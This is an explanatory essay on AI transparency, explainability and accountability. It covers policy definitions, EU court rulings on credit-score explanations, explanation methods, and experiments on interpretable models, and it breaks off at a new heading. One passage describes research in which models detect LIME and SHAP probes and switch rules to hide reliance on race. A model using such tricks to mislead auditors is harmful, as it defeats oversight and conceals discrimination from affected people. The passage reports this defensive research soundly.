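# Transparency requirements for AI systems and their relation to explainability and accountability

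## What transparency, explainability and accountability mean

Transparency requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) oblige organisations that build or use AI systems to disclose information about those systems. A requirement can be as small as a notice telling customers that they are chatting with a machine, or as large as a file of test results that a manufacturer must give to a regulator. Legislators and standards bodies usually justify such rules on two grounds. The first is explainability, meaning that people who receive a decision from an AI system should be able to learn why it was made. The second is accountability, meaning that someone should have to answer for the system when it does harm. Many policy documents treat transparency as the condition for both, and some use the terms almost interchangeably.

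### Three concepts and a refused benefit

Transparency means that a given audience can get information about an AI system, its development, its use or its developer. A disclosure is a single release of such information, to the public or to a named recipient. Explainability is the ability to give a particular person reasons they can understand for a system's output. Interpretable models are simple enough that a person can follow directly how the inputs produce the output. For more complicated models, engineers rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the output is produced. These explanations may be wrong, and their faithfulness is how accurately they describe what produced the output. Accountability means that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

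Suppose a city's welfare office uses a model to screen applications for housing benefit and refuses one applicant. The company that developed the model is its provider. The office is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work. The applicant is an affected person because the output is about her, even though she has never used the system.

The office might publish everything it has, including the code, the training records and the error rates for each district. If the model is a large neural network, nobody may be able to turn that material into a reason the applicant could follow, and if the city has no appeals body, nobody has to defend the refusal. The office is then transparent, but its model is not explainable and it is not accountable for the refusal. Suppose instead that the office uses a table of twelve points that any clerk could explain in two minutes, but keeps the table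 secret so that applicants cannot game it. The model is then explainable, but the applicant has no information and nowhere to complain.

Accountability can also exist with almost no transparency or explainability. The office might tell the public nothing and use a network whose individual scores no one can explain, while auditors privately examine a sample of refusals every year, question the director and can order repayment. The director would still have to justify the choice of network and the care taken in testing it. But the auditors need to see files, and the claim that accountability depends on transparency is based on that need.

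### The parts of a requirement

A transparency requirement has five parts: what must be disclosed, by whom, to whom, when, and whether anyone checks the result. What must be disclosed varies most. A rule may cover the fact that AI is in use, the data behind a model, the model itself, its test results, the reasons for an individual decision, incidents after release, or a company's own practices, such as how it decides that a model is safe to sell. An organisation can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* that telling users about the AI, explaining its processing to auditors and opening up the training data are separate tasks that need separate methods.

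Who discloses to whom depends on the supply chain. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024) summarises a 2024 meeting of officials, companies and academics in Singapore. Participants traced the flow of information from developers to deployers and from deployers to users, with regulators receiving information from both developers and deployers. Users need a plain notice, the main risks and a way to complain. A deployer that plans to retrain a model on its own data needs to know the model's size, components and update history. A regulator wants evidence about privacy, fairness and safety. This scheme poorly fits people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Chen gives the example of Alice, whom a bank refuses a loan without explanation. The summary counts her as a user, although the bank uses the system. Genovesi and colleagues treat affected non-users as a separate group, which includes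 a pedestrian near a self-driving vehicle and a job candidate whose papers are rated by a recruiter's software.

Information disclosed before a decision helps people choose whether to rely on a system, while information disclosed afterwards helps them contest what it did. How far readers can trust either kind depends on whether it has been checked, because an unchecked disclosure is an organisation's statement about itself. Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that a system meets stated requirements, so that others can justifiably rely on it. Because models, data and uses change, assurance also requires reassessment, which means judging a system or a safety commitment again after new evidence, a change or an incident.

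Publishing information about an AI system lets anyone examine it, including journalists, claimants' lawyers, competitors and people who want to trick the system. Chen lists the drawbacks: attackers may reconstruct training data or copy the model, firms may lose trade secrets, and compliance costs money. A regulator or auditor working in confidence can see far more at less risk, including source code and personal files that no welfare office could publish, but the public then has to trust their conclusions. A rule can combine the two approaches by requiring a full file for the authority and a summary for the public.

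### How policy documents use the words

Three influential texts show little agreement on what transparency covers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sets out its version in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses transparency in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. A High-Level Expert Group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), whose transparency requirement covers "the data, the system and the business models", as quoted in PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a guidance page from a European project on technology and law.

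| Text | Place of transparency | Information it covers | Place or meaning of explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | Shares a principle with explainability; accountability is separate | Use of AI, capabilities and limits; where feasible and useful, the data and logic behind an output | Affected people can understand how an outcome came about |
| NIST framework | Shares a heading with accountability | Design decisions, training data, model structure, intended uses, and who took which deployment decisions | A representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation |
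| Expert group's guidelines | One of seven requirements; accountability is another | Data, system and business models | A part of transparency, beside traceability and communication |

The OECD and NIST also differ on what the terms cover. The OECD holds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. NIST includes the model's structure in the scope of transparency, but asks organisations to consider protecting proprietary information. NIST also separates explainability, which concerns how a system reached a decision, from interpretability, which concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. Much of what the OECD calls explainability therefore falls under NIST's definition of interpretability. Engineers differ from both in calling a model interpretable when it is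 simple enough to follow.

Genovesi and colleagues compared seven documents, including the European guidelines, the European Union's AI Act and several technical standards, against 24 criteria. At least two team members read each document, and they settled disagreements in a larger group. No two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency, and three defined it unclearly or not at all. All seven called for information fitted to its audience, but only four clearly named testing or auditing organisations as an audience, and only two, the AI Act and a German specification, clearly named regulators or other authorities. A document can therefore call for transparency without clearly naming the readers with the most power to act on it. The team chose a small, mostly European set of texts and called the work a pilot, so the counts are weak evidence about policy worldwide.

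### Accountability as a relation

The term "accountability" is used even more loosely. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), calls it one of those concepts "that no one can be against" and proposes a definition narrow enough to test. Under this definition, an actor must be obliged, formally or informally, to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In practice, the actor first informs the forum, then the two debate the account, and finally the forum reaches a verdict.

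Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition, since some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because this distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The term "consequences" is deliberately broader than "punishment" and includes bad publicity. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot fine anyone but can expose a failure to a parliament that can press a minister. In the housing example, a hearing at which councillors can question the director and cut the budget counts as accountability, but a press release about the new model does not.

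Bovens argues that transparency, in the form of open government, is a very important prerequisite for accountability because forums need information. It falls short of accountability, however, because information can be published without scrutiny by any particular forum.

Bovens wrote about European public institutions, so applying the scheme to AI companies needs some care. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision. The same problem arises when one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a welfare office configures it. Voluntary reporting by a company to the public at large is a weak form of accountability under the scheme. Bovens leaves open whether such arrangements qualify as accountability, since they often lack the possibility of judgement and sanction. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens,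 distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality for which people praise an organisation, and a firm can claim it by itself. The mechanism requires a second party that can call the firm to account.

### The argument that transparency comes first

NIST expresses a common belief when it writes, "Accountability presupposes transparency." The argument is that an organisation discloses something about its system, and someone understands the disclosure and judges the organisation's conduct against a standard. A bad verdict brings a consequence, which leads the organisation to correct the system. The organisation then discloses how the corrected system works, so that the next judgement starts from current facts. The middle steps are Bovens's relation between actor and forum. The return to disclosure reflects what Bovens calls the learning perspective,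 in which accountability gives officials feedback and a reason to improve.

Without disclosure, the forum has to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or a run of complaints. The applicant for housing benefit may never ask about the model because she does not know it exists. NIST says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that outsiders struggle to tell whether an opaque one is accurate or fair.

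The office can disclose everything required and still leave people no better informed if they don't understand what it discloses. According to Chen, long documents such as licence agreements and privacy policies could serve as tools of transparency because the systems they covered were comprehensible. Chen considers certain modern AI systems so complex that full disclosure would mean little to users, who are often unwilling to read extensive documentation or unable to grasp highly technical material. An unfaithful explanation causes a different harm, because the applicant understands it but prepares her appeal against a reason that played no part in the refusal.

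Accountability also requires someone who understands the algorithm and has the job of judging it. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For example, publishing an error rate of eight per cent does not create accountability unless someone judges that rate against a standard. If that person cannot impose or trigger a consequence, the office responsible can accept the criticism and change nothing.

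Consequences can also be incomplete. The office may compensate the one applicant who won her appeal but leave the model unchanged, so the next applicant faces the same error. If it repairs the model but doesn't update the published description, auditors end up assessing a system that no longer exists.

An organisation's disclosure is therefore weak evidence that anyone can hold it to account. However, accountability can change behaviour without a sanction being imposed. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust beforehand. For example, a welfare office that expects hard questions in March may fix its model in February, and an observer who looked only for sanctions would miss this effect. Such anticipation still depends on the actor believing that the forum would question it and that sanctions could follow.

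### Seeing, knowing and governing

The best-known theoretical objection to transparency predates most AI transparency laws. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal and ask whether anyone can ever open a "black box", and whether opening it would be enough. Engineers with complete access to a neural network often cannot say why it produced a particular output, so seeing a system does not guarantee understanding it. Understanding does not guarantee control either, since an applicant who knows exactly why a model rejected her gains no power over the rule it applied.

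Defenders of transparency can reply that it may be necessary for accountability without being sufficient. Bovens and NIST both call it a prerequisite, and Bovens says that it is not enough. On that reading, Ananny and Crawford refute people who expect disclosure alone to produce accountability, but they don't refute the claim that accountability requires transparency.

The reply is sound, but a legislator who defends a disclosure rule as merely necessary must still say who will understand what is disclosed, judge it and impose consequences. The need for disclosure is also narrower than it first appears. The auditors in the housing example could count wrongful refusals and order repayment without examining the model. They would themselves need information about outcomes and the office's conduct, but it does not follow that the public must have the code.

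C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that transparency can damage the work it exposes. Experts notice things that outsiders cannot, and Nguyen thinks that having to work in public view pushes them towards principles they can explain to everyone, at the expense of their trained judgement. A caseworker who must defend each decision to newspaper readers, for example, may use only criteria that those readers accept. Nguyen also grants that experts whose reasoning nobody else can follow are free to lie, cheat or act on hidden bias. Confidential review by other experts eases the conflict somewhat, because the reviewers share the training that the public lacks, but the public must then trust two groups of experts.

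### Transparency as a set of answerable questions

Ananny and Crawford pointed out that calls for transparency often leave the audience and the question unspecified. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) addresses this weakness by defining a system as transparent to a role to the degree that its structure can provide answers to the legitimate questions of people in that role. Those questions come from people's existing rights, duties and practical responsibilities. For example, a job candidate may ask which criteria applied, and someone hearing an appeal may ask whether the recruiters followed the procedure.

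The formal version represents a decision process as a network. Its "sites" hold information, such as a CV or a score, and its "channels" turn information at some sites into information at others, as an interview or a scoring model does. A question is a set of alternative descriptions of the network. For example, "Did a person or a model score this candidate?" has two alternatives. What someone knows settles a question if it fits exactly one of the alternatives. A role is a triple, R = ⟨Q, S, V⟩, where Q is the set of legitimate questions, S is what people in the role know about the structure of the process, and V is what they can read in its records and live outputs. The system is transparent to R when S settles every question in Q about structure and V settles every question in Q about particular cases.

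The formalism implies that a partial disclosure can be accurate and still not explain a score. If six visible factors and one hidden factor all feed into the score, a person who sees only the six cannot conclude that they produced it, because the hidden factor may have overridden them.

Brännström and colleagues applied the scheme to a commercial AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering buying. They interviewed municipal staff and the provider for more than ten hours, drew up 24 questions for five roles, and compared the existing process with three ways of introducing the tool. In the lightest version, the tool only collected applications and filtered out people who lacked mandatory qualifications. In an intermediate version, its scores replaced the first human scoring. In the fullest version, it also excluded every applicant who scored below a cut-off before any person looked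 at them.

The software was identical in all three versions, but the answers differed. Under the lightest version, recruiters could tell whether a candidate met the criteria. Under the intermediate one, they could tell only partly, and under the fullest, they could not tell at all for candidates the tool had excluded. Some other questions became easier to answer. Before the tool was introduced, an appeals assessor could not tell whether recruiters had followed the designed procedure, because the recruiters made decisions in unminuted meetings. Under the intermediate version, the assessor could partly tell from the tool's records.

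The assessment also found that the provider sent some candidates' answers to outsourced human scorers, and that the recruiters' screens did not show which ones. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates had gone through human scoring. The case is unusual in combining disclosure, scrutiny and correction, but it is a favourable one, since both organisations were strongly committed to compliance and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the paid assessment.

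Defining transparency by role lets drafters list who is owed transparency and about what, and an auditor can check that list. The formalism does not determine which questions are legitimate, and it deliberately leaves out whether the recipient would understand the answers. Brännström and colleagues call answerability necessary but not sufficient. For example, a recruiter may have every answer on the list and still lack the authority to put a candidate back on the shortlist.

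## Credit scoring and the right to an explanation

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, entitles a person to obtain from an organisation "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she can state her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Courts have worked out much of what these provisions mean in disputes over credit scores, which estimate how likely someone is to pay.

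### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, gave its main judgment on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused to sign or extend a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer, known as CK, as a poor credit risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment.

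The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told CK. It had given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been weighted equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. The decision became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to act on it. The city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further since the judgment.

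CK then sued over the city's refusal, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also called for the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

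The Vienna court had a particular reason to want the explanation checked, because the information CK received showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The explanation was intelligible but apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

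### Whether the right existed at all

Scholars began arguing over whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation before the regulation applied. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and a recital cannot create a binding right. The binding articles use the phrase "logic involved", including Articles 13 and 14, which cover notices that organisations may have to give before any decision exists. On this reading, people could learn how a system works in general but could not demand the reasons for their own result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

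Credit scoring raised a further difficulty because one company calculates the score and another refuses the customer. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, had given a loan applicant a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The applicant had asked for €5,000 and had no negative payment history in SCHUFA's records, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA could say that it owed no explanation under Article 15 because it had made no decision. The lender had made the decision, but a lender in that position generally lacks the information needed to explain the score, as the law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* points out.

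The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, closed this gap. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract. The agency must then provide the explanation. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion rested on the factual finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. An agency whose customers use its scores as one consideration among many can therefore still argue that its scoring is not an automated decision.

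### What counts as an explanation

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025 settled the scholars' dispute largely in favour of Selbst and Powles. The CJEU held that Article 15 gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The Court relied on recital 71 but argued mainly from the purpose of the binding articles. The right to contest a decision would lose much of its value without an explanation, because people cannot properly contest a decision if they cannot understand the reasons for it.

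The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. An agency must explain its method even if the method is complicated. For a profile like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

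The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK one thing and the operator another, it has to explain how it arrived at the assessment the operator received. The Court did not, however, entitle every applicant to everything on the expert's list. An applicant who suspects that her explanation is false will usually need an authority or a court to check it.

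German law once strongly favoured credit agencies that claimed trade secrecy. In 2014, applying the law before the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's formula, its weights and the make-up of its comparison groups as trade secrets that prevailed over the interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025). Under the EU Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an agency that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant sees. The EU Court also held that EU law precludes a rule like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

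### Three ways to explain one score

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 600 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments,

where income is in thousands of euros a year, and accepts anyone with at least 650 points. An applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 600 + 80 − 40 = 640, and the lender refuses her.

This formula is an interpretable model, so the lender can explain the result by showing her the calculation, which she can repeat by hand. If she has never missed a payment, she can see that the lender's records contain a mistake and that it lowered her score by 40 points. The CJEU's objection is to complex formulas, and a table of points with a sentence explaining each line might well satisfy the court. If the model had hundreds of interacting factors, the lender would have no calculation this simple to show her.

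A feature contribution is the number of points that a fact about the applicant adds to or subtracts from her score, compared with some reference. If the reference is an average applicant who earns 50,000 and has missed half a payment, the reference score is 600 + 100 − 20 = 680, and our applicant is 40 points below it. Her lower income accounts for 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 points of that difference, and her extra half of a missed payment accounts for the remaining −40 × (1 − 0.5) = −20.

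The division is less obvious when features interact. Suppose the lender deducts another 20 points from anyone who both earns less than 45,000 and has missed at least one payment. The applicant now scores 620, which is 60 below the average. If we start from the average applicant and change income first, the score falls by 20, and then by 40 when we change the missed payments. If we change the missed payments first, they account for 20 and income for 40. The extra deduction always lands on whichever feature changes last. Shapley values, which come from Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, settle the matter by averaging over every possible order. Each feature here receives −30. For *n* features the general formula is

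φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature *i*. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With many features, the number of sets is huge, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

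A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. Under the original formula, she was 10 points short. Each extra thousand of income is worth 2 points, so an income of 45,000 would have brought her to the 650 she needed. With no missed payment, she would have scored 680. For a complicated model, software searches for small changes to the data that would move the score across the threshold. The lender can check each one by running the model again, without revealing the formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form of explanation in 2017, and it closely matches what the CJEU suggested the Vienna court could accept.

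### Putting the explanations to the test

A contribution depends heavily on the reference applicant. When the reference is the average above, income and missed payments contribute equally. If the lender instead compares the applicant with customers who on average earn 42,000 and have missed half a payment, the reference score is 664. Income then contributes only −4 points, while missed payments still contribute −20. Both accounts are arithmetically correct, but the applicant would draw different lessons from them. A lender that wants to draw attention away from a factor can choose a reference group whose average for that factor is close to the applicant's value.

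When a lender explains a refusal with a counterfactual, it chooses which change to mention, and there are usually many that would have reversed the decision. "Earn 5,000 more" is advice, but few people can follow it at will. "Have no missed payment" is useless as advice if the applicant's record is right, but very useful if the record is wrong, because it points to the error. A counterfactual also holds only for the model that produced it. If the lender raises the threshold to 670 next year, the applicant can get her pay rise and still be refused.

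Companies can also build models to deceive the software that explains them. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this with two popular tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME feeds a model many altered copies of a person's file and fits a simple formula to the outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values by mixing one person's data with other people's. Many of the resulting files describe people who could not exist. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these artificial files. Their model used a protected trait, such as race, to decide genuine cases, and switched to a harmless rule when the detector flagged a file. Both tools could then report the harmless rule as the reason for decisions based on the trait.

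The experiment proved that such deception is possible, but the team did not accuse any real lender of it. Slack and colleagues later extended the attack, in 2021, by training models whose counterfactuals looked equally demanding for different groups, although a tiny change to the file revealed a much easier route to acceptance for one group. In 2023 Gabriel Laberge and colleagues showed that a company can lower the importance SHAP assigns to a protected trait by carefully choosing the reference sample, without changing the model. To counter such deception, Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer published a method that year for detecting models that behave differently on artificial files.

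An applicant could not discover any of these tricks from the explanation she receives, but an auditor might. An auditor who can read the code may find the switch, and one who compares decisions on real applicants gives the detector no artificial files to recognise. This is another reason the CJEU's route through an authority or a court matters, provided that someone there has the skill and time to test the system.

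### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that lenders, courts and hospitals should replace black boxes with interpretable models instead of trying to explain them. If a post hoc explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, and a reader cannot tell whether she is one of them. Many engineers accept these errors because they believe that accuracy requires complexity. Rudin regards this as a myth when the data consist of meaningful columns such as income and payment history. In a 2018 competition on home-loan data run by the scoring company FICO, her team entered an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes.

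Rudin's first argument is strongest against tools like LIME, which replace the model with an approximation, and weaker against counterfactuals. The statement that an income of 45,000 would have passed is either true or false, and it does not approximate the whole model. But it is a very partial explanation, and the applicant learns nothing from it about how the lender treats anyone else.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is empirical, and it is more likely to hold for credit tables than for images or free text. Even in lending, a model that is slightly worse at predicting repayment will refuse some people who would have repaid, and they may care more about the loan than about the explanation. Rudin can answer that a lender should have to show, on its own data, that a simpler model loses accuracy before it buys a black box, which seems a reasonable demand for decisions about individuals. Simplicity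 also does not guarantee that people benefit, and some experiments on this question have had discouraging results.

Trade secrets are harder to protect for a simple model than for a complicated one, because a few honest explanations can reveal the whole formula. Three customers of the lender above could work it out by comparing their explanations. One earns €40,000 with one missed payment and scores 640, another earns €45,000 with one missed payment and scores 650, and a third earns €40,000 with none and scores 680. They can tell from the first two scores that each extra €1,000 of income adds 2 points, and from the first and third that a missed payment subtracts 40. They can then calculate the starting value of 600.

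SCHUFA has nevertheless moved closer to Rudin's position. PPC Land reports that in April 2025 the agency announced a score based on twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. Consumers receive a published number of points for each criterion and can add up their own score. The announcement is hard to reconcile with the view that a credit agency cannot survive without a secret formula. But there are still complaints about how transparent and comprehensible the new score is, and in June 2026 Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) published a report on them, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*.

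### A second right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains its own right to explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

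Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. The deployer must have based its decision on the system's output, but a human may have made the final choice. A bank whose employee reads a score and then refuses a loan could therefore owe an explanation even if the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions did not apply. Stanciu (2025) points out a gap in the article, which covers the deployer's own decision. If a credit agency operates the system and passes the output to a bank, the wording does not clearly cover the bank's refusal, although the customer needs protection just as much. The SCHUFA ruling solved a similar problem under the GDPR. An article on the research platform AlgoSoc accordingly expects the new right to have limited practical effect alongside the existing GDPR right.

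It is also unclear when applicants can start using this right. In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Under the revised timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Since the right depends on that classification, the safer reading is that applicants cannot rely on it until then. In the amending law's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, legislators justified the postponement by citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

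In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (EUR-Lex, 2025), a court in Sofia has already asked whether Article 86 entitles a customer to know how her phone company's software generated her invoices. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, judged in May that neither this reference nor a second one could yet succeed on Article 86, partly because of timing. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, lobbied for the article and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough to let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

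### What the applicant can do with the answer

For now, borrowers who are refused credit depend mainly on the GDPR, and national courts disagree about how much explanation it entitles them to. The most generous ruling came in November 2025, when the original SCHUFA case returned to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. As PPC Land reports, the court held that SCHUFA must say which data it used, rank them by their influence on the 85.96% score and explain how changes to them would alter it. SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret, but the judges saw little merit in a broader claim to secrecy, since the company had already promised to publish its next score in full. The order requires both contributions and counterfactuals. SCHUFA will have to choose a reference point for measuring the contributions, and that choice may determine which factor ranks first.

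Other courts have ruled against applicants without deciding what an explanation must contain. In April 2025 LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, found no automated decision in the case before it and therefore no duty to explain the scoring logic. It also accepted the credit agency's trade secrecy claim. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also required an actual decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain it because such scores can determine whether customers may pay by invoice or instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court agreed with the agency that possibly having contributed to some decision was not enough, and annulled the judgment because the lower court had not established that any particular decision had affected the man.

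Under this requirement, an applicant must show that a company relied heavily on her score before she can learn how the score was produced, but the company that refused her holds the evidence of that reliance. CK could point to an operator that had given the credit assessment as its reason for refusal. But a customer may never find out that a score was involved if an online shop just stops offering payment by invoice.

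An applicant who obtains an explanation can first use it to check the facts. If the lender in the example recorded a missed payment that never happened, she can demand a correction under the GDPR, and a fresh calculation would give her 680 points. She may not be able to demand a correction of the score itself. In *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025), the Bavarian court LG Landshut treated a score as a value judgement, which cannot be "incorrect".

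If her data are accurate, she can still contest the decision and ask a human to reconsider it where Article 22 grants that right. The explanation lets her respond to the reasons for the decision, for instance by arguing that she missed the payment during a hospital stay and has paid on time ever since. The reviewer must reconsider the case but may reach the same result. She can also complain to the data protection authority, as both CK and the SCHUFA applicant did. The Wiesbaden court ordered the authority in Hesse to act against SCHUFA but let it choose how. The ruling came more than seven years after the bank refused the €5,000 loan, and the court allowed an appeal.

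## Experiments in which people were shown how a model works

A customer who appeals an automated refusal to a human reviewer depends on that reviewer noticing when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether reviewers who can see how a model works will follow its good advice and correct its mistakes, as designers of interpretable models often expect. Most of the results contradicted this expectation.

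### Pricing apartments with the formula in view

The team recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway, and most also saw a statistical model's prediction. Some also saw the model's formula, with the weight of each fact, while others saw a black box that gave only the prediction. The model used either two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. The four versions gave practically identical predictions, so any difference in people's estimates between them came from the presentation.

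The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers chose the last two apartments to make the model fail. Every version of the model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction.

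People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so making the model simple and visible did help people understand it. But on the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the eight-fact black box. People with any version of the model estimated ordinary prices better than people without one, but on average they would have done better by copying its predictions.

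People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people who could not. The other misleading case was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the researchers could compare estimates with its selling price. People who saw the formula misjudged that price by more than people who used a black-box model, and people without a model made smaller errors than people with one. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

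### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in a visible formula distracted people from the apartment. Someone busy with weights and sums may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The results for the eight-fact formula, which put the most information on the screen, fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, people shown this formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from those predictions on ordinary apartments, and made the largest pricing errors. However, the team found this pattern only when it went back over the data.

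The third experiment tested whether people would revise their own estimates further for a simple, visible model. Its 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

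Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. The average weight did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex black box. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

The researchers thought anchoring might help explain the change. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula could guess its inflated prediction correctly, and that high number was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. In the third, they saw their own first estimate instead.

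The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction, the step suspected of anchoring their estimates. People who saw the formula still corrected the model's predictions for unusual apartments less than people with a black box did. Some participants also saw a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The notice improved estimates overall, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

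The result supports the overload explanation but does not prove it. The notice identified exactly what to look for, so it could also have helped someone who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted the formula to allow for them. The researchers only inferred inattention from prices. They suggest that decision-makers record their own judgement before seeing a model, and that software hide the formula until someone asks for it. The third experiment makes the first suggestion plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to judge before or after seeing the model.

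### Explanations that persuade

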